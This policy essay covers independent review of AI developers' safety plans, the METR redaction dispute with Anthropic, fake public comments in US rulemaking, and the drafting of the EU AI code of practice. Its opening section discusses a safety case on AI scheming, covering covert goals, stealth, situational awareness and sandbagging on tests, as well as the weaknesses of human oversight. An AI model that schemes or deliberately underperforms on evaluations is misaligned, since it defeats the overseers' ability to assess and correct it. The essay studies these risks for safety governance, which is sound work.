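The review of Google DeepMind's safety case shows how much people can learn without private access. The case concerned scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind researchers argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. They reasoned that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and have at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and of its surroundings. They then used test results to argue that the model lacked at least one of these abilities.

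Barrett and colleagues came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI. Six people each worked about one day a week for three months. Between them they knew system safety, AI governance, machine learning and AI testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team relied on public material.

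The team used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method for examining how evidence supports each claim and finding "defeaters", which are specific reasons to doubt a step. Each member first read the paper alone and listed concerns, to reduce the risk of group-think. The team then asked what decision the case was meant to support, checked its logic, made its own model of the system, and worked out four routes by which the AI could cause severe harm. Two members each examined every step in one branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. The team also looked for counterexamples, weighed the test results, and wrote three "counter-cases" against relying on the safety case. Throughout, the reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the authors' tendency to look for confirmation.

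Many of the problems the reviewers found were in the definitions. The paper did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers adopted their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in one incident. It did not explain whether the safety claim covered just the language model or also the tools, memory and safeguards around it. It said the case applied to "internal deployment", but this could mean a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls products such as Android and Chrome. The paper also gave no clear account of what would make the case expire, although the case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to improve.

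The reviewers' most important criticism was of the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled humans from sabotaging a company. It described its support for this as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They gave two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent mistaken orders for 45 minutes.

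These examples weaken DeepMind's claim without refuting it. They show that one change can pass ordinary controls and do enormous damage even when nobody hides anything. But Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, and both cases were accidents. A model trying to cause such damage might still need some stealth to make a harmful change look like an honest mistake. But it might not need to match the most skilled human at stealth, and the safety case depended on that higher requirement.

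The test results also supported less than DeepMind needed. The reviewers judged that the results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own stealth and awareness tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked these abilities in real use. The tests for situational awareness were narrow, the stealth tests overlapped, and DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The counter-cases also included the objections that human overseers get tired and can trust AI too readily, and that testing a product cannot replace checking the organisation that builds and runs it.

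Without private evidence, the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. This affects how harsh their verdict should be, because they applied the standard for a release decision. They also had no access to an internal hazard analysis, a detailed description of human oversight, or an estimate of the remaining risk. DeepMind may have had these documents and left them out, so the gaps the reviewers found in the published argument don't show that the company had failed to deal with them.

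Working from outside was also inefficient. The team spent time reconstructing a model of the system and its possible hazards that DeepMind might have been able to supply. The reviewers wrote that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before going further. Even so, a small team with limited contact was able to find significant criticisms of a leading company's safety argument because DeepMind had published it.

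### What METR could not publish in November 2026

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research had the opposite strengths and weaknesses to the DeepMind review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews, examined internal data, and took no payment. The assessment took around six person-months, about 50% more than the DeepMind review, and gave the reviewers much better access to facts.

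METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended significantly on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

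Readers can therefore check only part of the case. METR estimates that Anthropic's index of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. The public numbers alone are compatible with almost no acceleration or with nearly a tripling, and readers cannot see most of the evidence that led METR to settle on about two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

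The secrecy is harder to defend because the evidence was ambiguous. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Other experts might reach different conclusions from the same evidence, so a trusted reviewer's summary is a poor substitute for it.

Private access let METR correct the public picture on one important point. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Anthropic's policy uses a doubling as a threshold for stronger precautions. In its *Review of the "Risks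 from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

The November redactions also show a weakness in Anthropic's materiality test, which is whether redactions bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the company. Here Anthropic broadly agreed with METR, and the redacted evidence supported their shared conclusion. The four tests did not formally govern this assessment, but a reviewer applying them literally could have called these redactions immaterial. METR's own question, whether its findings depend significantly on redacted information, works better because it also covers evidence for conclusions that both sides accept.

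Members of the UK Parliament then asked for the full text. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, citing commercial sensitivity and the danger of accelerating other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but argued that Anthropic could still share it in confidence with a committee responsible for scrutiny. That is a strong reply to the argument about competitors, if the committee can keep the document secure.

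### What should be public by default

A plan's claims, definitions and reasoning should be public unless the developer can justify removing a particular passage. Many of Barrett and colleagues' criticisms were about missing information that DeepMind could probably have supplied at little risk, such as what it meant by severe harm and who would use the model. Developers should also publish their test results, including how many tests they ran and under what conditions, so that readers can spot cherry-picking. There is a much stronger case for keeping exact test questions, training methods and ways around safeguards secret.

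Comments can be public too, but there is good reason to hold them until the comment period ends, so that early comments don't steer later ones. Barrett and colleagues similarly formed their views separately before discussing them. Comments can be published without names. The developer's replies should appear beside the comments, because a criticism answered privately can disappear without anyone else knowing why.

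| Item | Default | Good reason to withhold part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Claims, definitions, scope and argument | Public | A detail would help an attacker |
| Test results, number of tests and conditions | Public | A result would reveal a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed |
| Test questions, attack methods and training details | Vetted reviewers only | No special reason needed, but the public should know that the material exists and what it supports |
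| Comments | Public after the deadline | Dangerous details or personal information |
| Developer's replies | Public | The reply contains a genuine secret, in which case a summary should replace it |
| Final verdict and reasoning | Public | Specific evidence is confidential, but the verdict must state whether it depends on that evidence |

The developer should have to justify each redaction separately, and a reviewer who has read the passage should say publicly whether the justification is sound. If the verdict depends heavily on hidden evidence, at least one other qualified group, such as a regulator or a second review team, should see that evidence. Redactions should have an expiry date where possible. Many commercial secrets lose their value as models become obsolete, so a passage that would help a competitor today may be harmless in two years. Outsiders could still use it then to check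 whether the reviewers were right.

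## How can public comment survive mass campaigns, false identities and AI-written text?

A public comment is useful to the people judging a safety plan if it contains a fact or an argument they had missed. If someone points out that a developer tested a model without the software tools that real users will give it, 20,000 copies of the comment would not make the criticism any stronger. American rulemaking, in which federal agencies take comments on draft rules, rests on the same idea. The law entitles interested people to submit "data, views, or arguments". Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive.

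Many people treat comments as votes. The law professor Richard Pierce blames this belief for both mass campaigns and fake comments. He argues that the number of comments on each side does not reliably measure public opinion and should not affect the decision. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, published his statement with its *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021).

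Nina Mendelson, in another statement published there, agrees that rulemaking is not a popular vote but thinks ordinary people's views still count when a decision involves values. In the early 2000s, the US Coast Guard decided to create live-fire zones for weapons practice in the Great Lakes. It considered the zones justified and minimally risky but eventually abandoned the idea. Mendelson argues that the Coast Guard would have detected strong public resistance if it had seriously sought comments.

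Safety plans raise questions of evidence, such as whether a test drew out a model's full ability. They also raise questions that are partly about values, such as how much risk of catastrophe to accept in return for a useful product. Counting comments doesn't settle either question, but the people who would bear the risk have a claim to be heard on how much to accept.

### The net neutrality docket of 2017

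In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, moved to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. The agency received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to Arbel (2021) of the Associated Press.

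Two sources produced about nine-tenths of the fakes. Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million to generate more than 8.5 million of them in favour of repealing net neutrality, or about 50 cents each, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. (Pierce puts internet providers' payments to consultants higher, at $8.2 million.) One college student filed another 7.7 million in support of net neutrality.

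The two sides' fakes were about equal in number, so as votes they roughly cancelled out, but they still did damage. Randolph May, who had commented in every net neutrality proceeding for fifteen years, wrote in a third statement to the Administrative Conference of the United States that the flood often overwhelmed the FCC's filing system and made it almost impossible to search for comments that might contain relevant data.

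The industry campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketers, which used the identities of millions of people without their knowledge or consent. Three of them, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed in 2021 to pay $4.4 million in penalties and surrendered profits, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Three more, LCX, Lead ID and Ifficient, agreed to pay $615,000, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud. A client that orders comments in bulk without asking where they come from therefore seems to run little legal risk.

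Schneier on Security (2021) said investigators caught the scheme because it was fairly crude, and warned that AI would let people produce genuine-seeming comments on the same scale.

### A comment counter that anyone could change

Until September 2026, anyone could inflate the comment count on regulations.gov, the website where more than 200 US agencies take comments, without writing fake comments. Anyone who attached a file could state that it contained comments from several people and enter any number up to 999,999, which the site then added to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, describe testing this on a Bureau of Land Management docket. The count rose from 310 to more than a million by the next day.

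The form made sense because a petition with 5,000 signatures is easier to handle than 5,000 identical letters, and the Administrative Conference had suggested that agencies welcome such joint comments. But the site accepted whatever number people typed, and journalists relied on the total. They reported 500,000 comments on a White House budget office proposal to change the rules for federal grants, when the site had posted about 164,000.

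The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September. Six days later it relabelled the count to make clear that it includes unpublished submissions, but it did not correct the old totals.

| Docket | Shown as received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management test docket | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | The researchers' own test |
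| Budget office grant rules | 496,606 | 164,654 | Probably numbers typed into the form, some of which may represent real petitions |
| Maintenance order for one Airbus Canada model | 656,575 | 4 | Probably inflation, though the researchers cannot prove it |
| Copyright Office rule on royalty payments | 91,510 | 0 | Same |
| Environmental Protection Agency rule on protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | Mostly the agency's habit of posting one letter to represent many identical ones |

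Large distortions appear to be rare. In a random sample of 300 proposed rules, Marcum and Haddad found that the two numbers were close for most of them. The last row of the table shows why a gap is not proof of cheating. Anyone who takes comments on a safety plan could avoid such gaps by counting only the documents they hold and reporting petition signatures separately.

### False names and suspected AI text

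Several recent cases come from American disputes over energy. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The district had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

Before its decision, the board received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered" advocacy platform, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation. Most items on the board's agenda draw a handful of comments. Agency insiders told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision. However, a federal prosecutor had also threatened to challenge any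 penalties on gas appliances in court, and many people spoke against the rules at the meeting, so the emails may not have changed the outcome.

Staff at the district had good reason to be suspicious. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that the district itself had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages that appeared to come from different people came from the same CiviClick address. Staff contacted 172 of the named senders, and five replied. Two confirmed their comments, and three knew nothing about them. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of false comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample probably wasn't random, since people who had never written to the district might be more likely to reply. The district concluded that it could not tell.

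It is also unclear whether AI wrote any of the comments. CiviClick's chief executive denied using it in this campaign, but the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, then learned that the named senders had not written them. CiviClick is also under scrutiny for its part in those emails. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people named on comments against air-quality rules said they had never sent any. Speak4, the firm behind that campaign, also advertises its use of AI.

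In 2026, the Ohio Power Siting Board refused a permit for Crossroads Solar, a 94-megawatt solar farm, citing "consistent and substantial opposition" from residents and local governments. Canary Media's *Are faked public comments about to tank an Ohio solar farm?* (2026) had already reported that dozens of the opposing comments appeared to be fabricated. The reporters looked up 34 suspect commenters in voter and address listings and could match only one to the town given, according to Solar Builder's *Did fake public comments cancel a 94 MW Ohio solar project?* The company seeking the permit had first identified the comments, and people can be missing from such listings for innocent reasons, but the reporters' own check supports most of the company's complaint.

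Kowalski reports in *Ohio blocks big solar farm, despite apparently fake public comments* that the board acknowledged the problem but said there was substantial opposition regardless. The board had some grounds for this, since the local governments had opposed the project under their own names. However, after the company removed duplicates, anonymous comments and comments from senders it could not verify, it found that nearly half of the remaining comments from nearby towns supported the project.

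Heidi Gorovitz Robertson, a law professor, argued that the board should have asked whether the objections had a factual basis and whether the company's plans already dealt with them. Fake comments do much less harm to a regulator that works this way, because a claim that water will be contaminated would need evidence whether or not the resident making it was real. By August, Ohio's regulators had done little to prevent a repeat, according to SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026).

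The evidence of false names in these cases is much stronger than the evidence of AI writing. A good defence should therefore start with false names, which reviewers can check without guessing whether a machine wrote the text.

### What the Administrative Conference advises

The Administrative Conference of the United States distinguishes between mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments. It does not regard mass comments as improper and mainly offers ways to process them faster. It advises agencies to let people whose names were misused ask for the comment to be anonymised or removed, even after the deadline, and to note in the docket that they flagged or removed it. If an agency relies on information in a comment it knows is falsely attributed, the Conference says it should publish an anonymised version, which is sensible because the information may still be accurate.

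The Conference's advice on computer-generated comments is more dated. It defined them as comments whose substance comes from software, and advised agencies to flag them or store them separately where feasible. But people can now have a chatbot turn a few rough points into a polished letter, and those who write English poorly have good reason to. There is no clear line between such a letter and a computer-generated one, and any valid criticism in it is worth having. Reviewers would do better to check the facts and sources a comment cites, because AI sometimes invents them.

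The Conference returned to the subject in April 2026, when it sought consultants to study how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments, including with AI tools, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* lists the Conference's October request for public views on the same topic, due by 28 December. The consultants' work will go to a full meeting of the Conference in December 2027 or June 2028, so agencies will probably wait at least a year for new advice, which they need not follow. The 2021 recommendation deliberately left open how much weight the number of comments should carry, and the announcement of the new project does not mention that question.

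### Checking who sent a comment

Asking the named sender to confirm a comment is probably the cheapest useful check. The website emails a link to the address on the comment and accepts the comment only after someone clicks it. If a campaign has used a real person's name and email address, that person can ignore the link. The Southern California district asked for confirmation only afterwards, and when 167 people didn't reply, it couldn't tell why. If it had asked at the start, those comments would not have been counted. But a fraudster who invents a person can also set up an email address for them, and some genuine commenters will miss the message. The district is considering a secure comment portal.

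Agencies can also make commenters pass a test that is hard for software, such as identifying pictures. The Administrative Conference recommends that agencies with their own comment websites consider using one. The test slows automated submissions at little cost, but a person paid to submit false comments can pass it easily.

A full identity check, against an official document or register, would stop most invented people and let the organiser limit each person to one comment. But it is expensive and creates a store of personal data that thieves may want. It would also discourage some of the people whose comments are most valuable, such as an engineer who knows that an AI company misreported a test and could lose their job if their name leaked. People without the right documents, a smartphone or spare time may give up.

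This is a convincing objection to checking every commenter's identity, but identity matters only for some comments. Readers can check an argument that a step in a safety case does not follow without knowing who wrote it, but they need a reason to believe someone who claims to have seen a hidden test result. Mendelson similarly argues that an agency should take into account that a comment on disability rules comes from a wheelchair user.

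Proof of identity could therefore be optional. A commenter who relies on personal knowledge could prove who they are in confidence to an independent intermediary, which would publish the comment as coming from, say, "a current employee". Even that label might identify someone on a small team, so the commenter should approve the wording. Reviewers could treat unverified inside information as a lead to investigate. The organiser could include poorer people by accepting comments by post or telephone, or through libraries and local groups, though this would take some staff time.

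The developer should not run these checks on comments about its own plan. In Ohio, the company that wanted the permit looked for fakes among its opponents, which was useful but not neutral. An AI developer would have the same reason to examine its critics more closely than its supporters. An outside organiser could check every comment in the same way, or a random sample from each side if there were too many to check them all.

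### Making floods less rewarding

Software can group identical or nearly identical comments so staff read each text once. This is cheap, and some federal agencies already do it. But a commenter may add an original paragraph to a form letter, so the Administrative Conference suggests that agencies could pick out and post the parts that differ. People also want to see that their comment arrived. Mendelson adds that someone who borrows a campaign's wording deserves the same respect as a company whose lawyers drafted its comment.

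Grouping comments by matching their words is less effective now that a campaign can use AI to express one point in 20,000 different ways. Reviewers must then group comments by argument, which takes more judgement.

Hiding the total number of comments would remove the figure that campaigns try to inflate and journalists like to quote. But the Conference advises that any total an agency reports should include duplicates, and if agencies kept the total secret, campaigners would announce their own totals and nobody could correct them. A reasonable compromise is to show no running count while comments are open, then publish the number of distinct arguments and the size of each group. This would keep some useful information, since in Mendelson's view a large volume of comments can be a "yellow flag" that an agency should find out why people are upset.

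Commenters could also be required to disclose who paid for their work. Matt Klink, the consultant behind the Southern California campaign, did not answer when reporters asked who had funded it. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, but that does not show that the utility paid. In the Bay Area, Chevron gave $150,000 to a group accused of using AI to fight a rule on heat pumps (Green, 2026, *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*). Readers of a docket would want to know about such a payment, and commenters could disclose it in one line on a form.

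Companies can get around a weak disclosure rule by paying through another organisation, so the form should require commenters to name the original source of the money. This won't catch people who lie. A good argument still deserves consideration when whoever makes it has a known interest, as with Cohere's criticism of Chatbot Arena.

A refundable deposit would make flooding more expensive. At $5 per comment, the industry campaign that submitted 8.5 million fake comments in 2017 would have needed more than $42 million for deposits, about ten times what it spent. But $5 would deter some poor people, while a company filing one long technical comment would hardly notice it. Someone would also have to decide who forfeits the money, and a developer with that power could use it against critics. Limiting the number of comments per person would avoid charging anyone, but it works only if the organiser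 can tell people apart. Deposits and limits are easiest to justify for organisations that submit comments in bulk. Regulations.gov already has a separate channel for them, so a deposit required only there would not affect someone submitting a single comment.

### Asking a random sample instead

A random sample is a much better way for a reviewer to learn what the public thinks than a docket. With 1,000 people chosen at random, the margin of error is about three percentage points, provided that most of them respond. A margin of error can't be calculated for 22 million volunteers, because people who choose to write may differ from everyone else. False identities are also much less of a problem when the organiser chooses the participants.

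Unlike a poll, a citizens' panel gives its members time to hear evidence and question experts. A panel would suit a question such as how much risk of a major accident is acceptable, but most people could not learn in a few days to judge whether a test measured a model's full ability. Panels are expensive because the organiser has to recruit members, pay them and prepare the material. Whoever writes that material can influence the result, so critics of the plan should help write it.

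The organiser could instead invite experts or representatives of affected groups. They know more and cost less than a random panel, but whoever issues the invitations can leave out the harshest critics. A developer that chose the panel could pick friendly commenters, just as it can pick friendly reviewers. An open docket is still needed alongside any panel, so that people with important information can comment even if nobody thought to invite them.

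### Who comments when there is no campaign?

Most dockets never receive a very large number of comments. Marcum and Paine counted 19.8 million published comments in 62,432 rulemaking dockets on regulations.gov, an average of just over 300 per docket. A small number of dockets account for much of the total, and very large ones are becoming more common. The site published about 46,000 comments a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A draft safety plan from a famous AI company might attract a mass campaign, but a technical revision to such a plan probably would not.

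When a docket draws few comments, most of the serious ones may come from people paid to write them. According to Mendelson, studies consistently find that industry groups and regulated companies "punch above their weight" in the comment process. Mendelson gives no figures but cites their greater resources, their access to meetings with officials and their ability to apply political pressure.

An agency may be right to change its rule in response to this kind of influence, because a company that operates the equipment may know things the agency doesn't. But private meetings and political pressure can also change a decision without improving the argument. Checks for fake and duplicate comments don't prevent this, because the comments are genuine and often well researched.

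AI safety plans seem especially prone to the problem. Rival developers, cloud companies and large customers can assign staff to a draft for weeks. Few unpaid outsiders could match the four person-months that went into the DeepMind review. Organised groups fill only part of the gap. In Mendelson's example, an agency might expect a union to defend truck drivers' interests, but unions represent only about 10% of US wage workers.

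The most direct remedy is to pay independent people to comment on the technical parts of a plan, with money the developer does not control. Narrower questions would also help. The Administrative Conference advises agencies to name the specific issues and information they want comments on. An outsider with one free afternoon could then examine a single definition or test instead of the whole plan.

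Private lobbying is harder to counter. The organiser could publish a note of the arguments made at every meeting about the draft, so that others could reply before the deadline, but a determined lobbyist might still avoid this by making their main arguments by phone. The organiser can also check partway through the comment period who has not commented and approach them directly, while there is still time to change the plan.

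## What did the EU's open drafting of its AI code show?

Between September 2024 and July 2025, thirteen independent experts wrote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, with advice from more than a thousand people. The drafting is the largest test so far of open participation in writing safety duties for AI developers. The organisers checked participants in advance, which protected the process from the fake identities and floods of comments that American agencies have faced. They handled private access less well, and participants still disagree about how much the largest companies influenced the text.

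### Who could take part

Anyone interested in the subject could respond to a first consultation in summer 2024, which drew almost 430 submissions. The drafts that followed were public, but only accepted participants could comment on them. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024) set different conditions for each kind of applicant.

| Applicant | What the applicant had to show |
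|---|---|
| Developer of general-purpose models | Existing or planned operations in the EU |
| Other company or industry association | Existing or planned operations in the EU, and a legitimate interest |
| Civil society or rightsholders' organisation | A presence in the EU, a legitimate interest, and that it represented an affected group |
| Academic or other independent expert | Relevant expertise, with no EU presence needed |

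Organisations also had to be listed in the EU's Transparency Register, a public list of lobbyists. These rules would have stopped most invented commenters, but they were stricter for charities than for companies, because a charity had to prove that it represented a wider group while a company could represent just itself.

The call required experts to show expertise, but it checked independence only for those who wanted to lead the drafting. The law firm Steptoe (2024) announced that one of its partners, who advises clients, had become an "independent expert" in the group drafting the code. The partner was not one of the thirteen people who led the drafting. The label "independent expert" is therefore not evidence that someone has no stake in the outcome.

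The European Commission reports final totals of more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. These totals measure participation, but not how carefully anyone considered the submissions.

### How the AI Office chose the drafters

The AI Office appointed chairs and vice-chairs for four working groups: transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. The appointees included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. They were unpaid and had to combine the submissions into drafts.

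Candidates could not have any financial or other interest that might affect their independence, and they had to declare any direct or indirect interest in the code. But the call did not explain how the office would verify these declarations, and it said only that the office "might" publish them. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) includes short biographies that mention past jobs in government, universities and, in one case, DeepMind. Readers can't tell from a biography whether someone holds shares in an AI company or depends on one for research money.

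Three members of the European Parliament from different parties asked the Commission how it was selecting the chairs. The Commission announced the names about a week later and had still not answered, according to Kroet (2024), *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code*.

### Three drafts in four months

The drafters worked fast because the AI Act called for a finished text by May 2025. They missed that date by about two months.

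| Draft | Published | Written feedback due | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14 November 2024 | 28 November | 14 days |
| Second | 19 December 2024 | 15 January | 27 days, over Christmas and New Year |
| Third | 11 March 2025 | 30 March | 19 days |
| Final | 10 July 2025 | No further round | None |

The chairs received 354 written responses to the first draft, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). They then had three weeks to read them, about 17 a day, and publish a new version. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they warned that where a passage had not changed, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". Someone whose criticism produced no change therefore couldn't tell whether the chairs had rejected it or not yet considered it.

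The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) gave participants fixed answers for each measure, such as removing it entirely or substantially editing it. It limited comments on the draft as a whole to 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words. Fixed answers are quick to process, but they mostly show how many people like a measure.

The open questions in the draft were a better idea because they let people comment on only the part they knew. For example, the chairs asked what would make an outside evaluator "appropriate" and when outside assessment might be unnecessary.

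Participants also met online, where the Commission says they could give spoken feedback, question the chairs and answer polls. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl, gives a less favourable account based on interviews with participants. According to the investigation, people submitted questions in advance and voted for their favourites, and the organisers normally considered the top ten. People sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before seeing the document under discussion.

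With hundreds of people in a meeting, some way to filter questions was needed. But voting favours questions that many people already understand, and a technical flaw that only one engineer has noticed may get a single vote. Participants also had no full list of who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council wrote down the names that appeared on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

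### The developers' separate workshops

In each drafting round, the AI Office invited companies that develop general-purpose models to workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings open to every participant. It explained that the code was mainly addressed to these companies. This is a good reason to consult them closely, because they know which tests are practical and what the tests would cost.

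The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. The chairs listed developers' responses at the workshop among the sources for the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024). Developers could also contribute through the consultation, as the other participants had, so they had an extra chance to influence the starting text.

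The workshops followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. To compensate, the AI Office promised every participant "high-level" minutes, according to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024). In December the Commission said it had taken minutes and would share them. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said in spring 2025 that participants had not received them. If so, other participants could not have corrected a developer's mistaken claim to the chairs, because they would not have known about it.

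Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list, so the list had just over thirty names. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

### What happened to outside assessment

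The rule on independent assessment shows how a safety duty changed during the drafting. The first draft required developers to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model that posed systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models, and to give independent researchers a meaningful chance to study the model after release. Developers also had to report the results of a review of their risk evidence, and this review had to be external "at higher levels of severity". Outside experts might also review the safety framework and the report on each model.

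However, much of this was vague. The general commitment applied "as appropriate", and the draft did not define how much testing was sufficient or who counted as independent. A developer could have read it as requiring a lot of testing or very little.

The final code is clearer about testing but requires less outside review. It still requires outside testing, unless the model is comparably safe to an earlier one or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. But it no longer requires outsiders to review a developer's risk evidence when the danger is severe.

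A nonprofit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that technology companies had pushed back against external evaluation, though much less than against the copyright rules. One lobby paper on the third draft proposed making outside assessment optional, with the chairs merely encouraging it when a model posed risks beyond those of existing models, the developer lacked its own expertise, and qualified assessors were available.

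The final exceptions resemble two of those conditions, but lobbying may not have produced them. The chairs had raised both issues months earlier, when they asked in the first draft when outside assessment would be "counterproductive or unnecessary" and how to allow for "the current immaturity of the industry". They may have reached the exceptions on their own, or heard about these problems from developers at the October workshop. Outside testing also remained the default, contrary to the paper's main request.

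### Did the companies get their way?

The evidence of influence is stronger for the list of risks that developers must assess. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained confidential papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" from the mandatory list to the optional one. The chairs made that change in the third draft. They also softened several copyright duties that the companies had opposed, for example by replacing a check of outside datasets with "reasonable efforts" to get information about them.

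The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the drafting. Wavestone, one of the three contractors, helps French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and received a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to the Accenture group, which sells AI services. The third, the Centre for European Policy Studies, counts Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Insiders said the contractors reviewed or summarised written feedback. Someone summarising feedback can leave out a good criticism, so these ties matter even if the contractors wrote none of the code. The investigation describes no case in which they did this, and Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom it quotes, said such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest.

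Kroet (2025) reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two groups prepared a complaint about the consultants, addressed to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies. Kroet also reports that the Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others. This denial is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own call, which offered developers extra workshops. A better defence is the Commission's argument that the people who must follow a code should help make it workable. The chairs had written in the first draft that they were trying to make the process as transparent and accessible as possible.

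In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of again giving a few leading American companies privileged access as it finished the text. By then, other participants had no further draft to comment on.

The companies thought the process was biased against them. In January 2025 Google complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued that the code went beyond the Act. Another lobby paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" and described the working groups as led by civil society. After the third draft, European industry associations were still asking for a more "balanced, effective and pragmatic" text in *A Code of Practice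 that works for Europe* (2025). The companies were outnumbered, as Google said, but only they met the drafters separately, so the number of participants on each side is a poor measure of influence.

### What the unpublished comments could have shown

The Commission published the drafts but not the individual responses to them. Outsiders can therefore see that a passage changed in the way companies wanted, but they usually can't see who else wanted the change or what reasons they gave.

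Other groups sometimes asked for cuts too. In its published response to the second draft, the European policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, recommended removing the automated use of models for AI research from the list of systemic risks. Some AI developers themselves treat this as a serious danger. If the chairs had removed it, a reader who had seen only the companies' papers might have blamed the companies.

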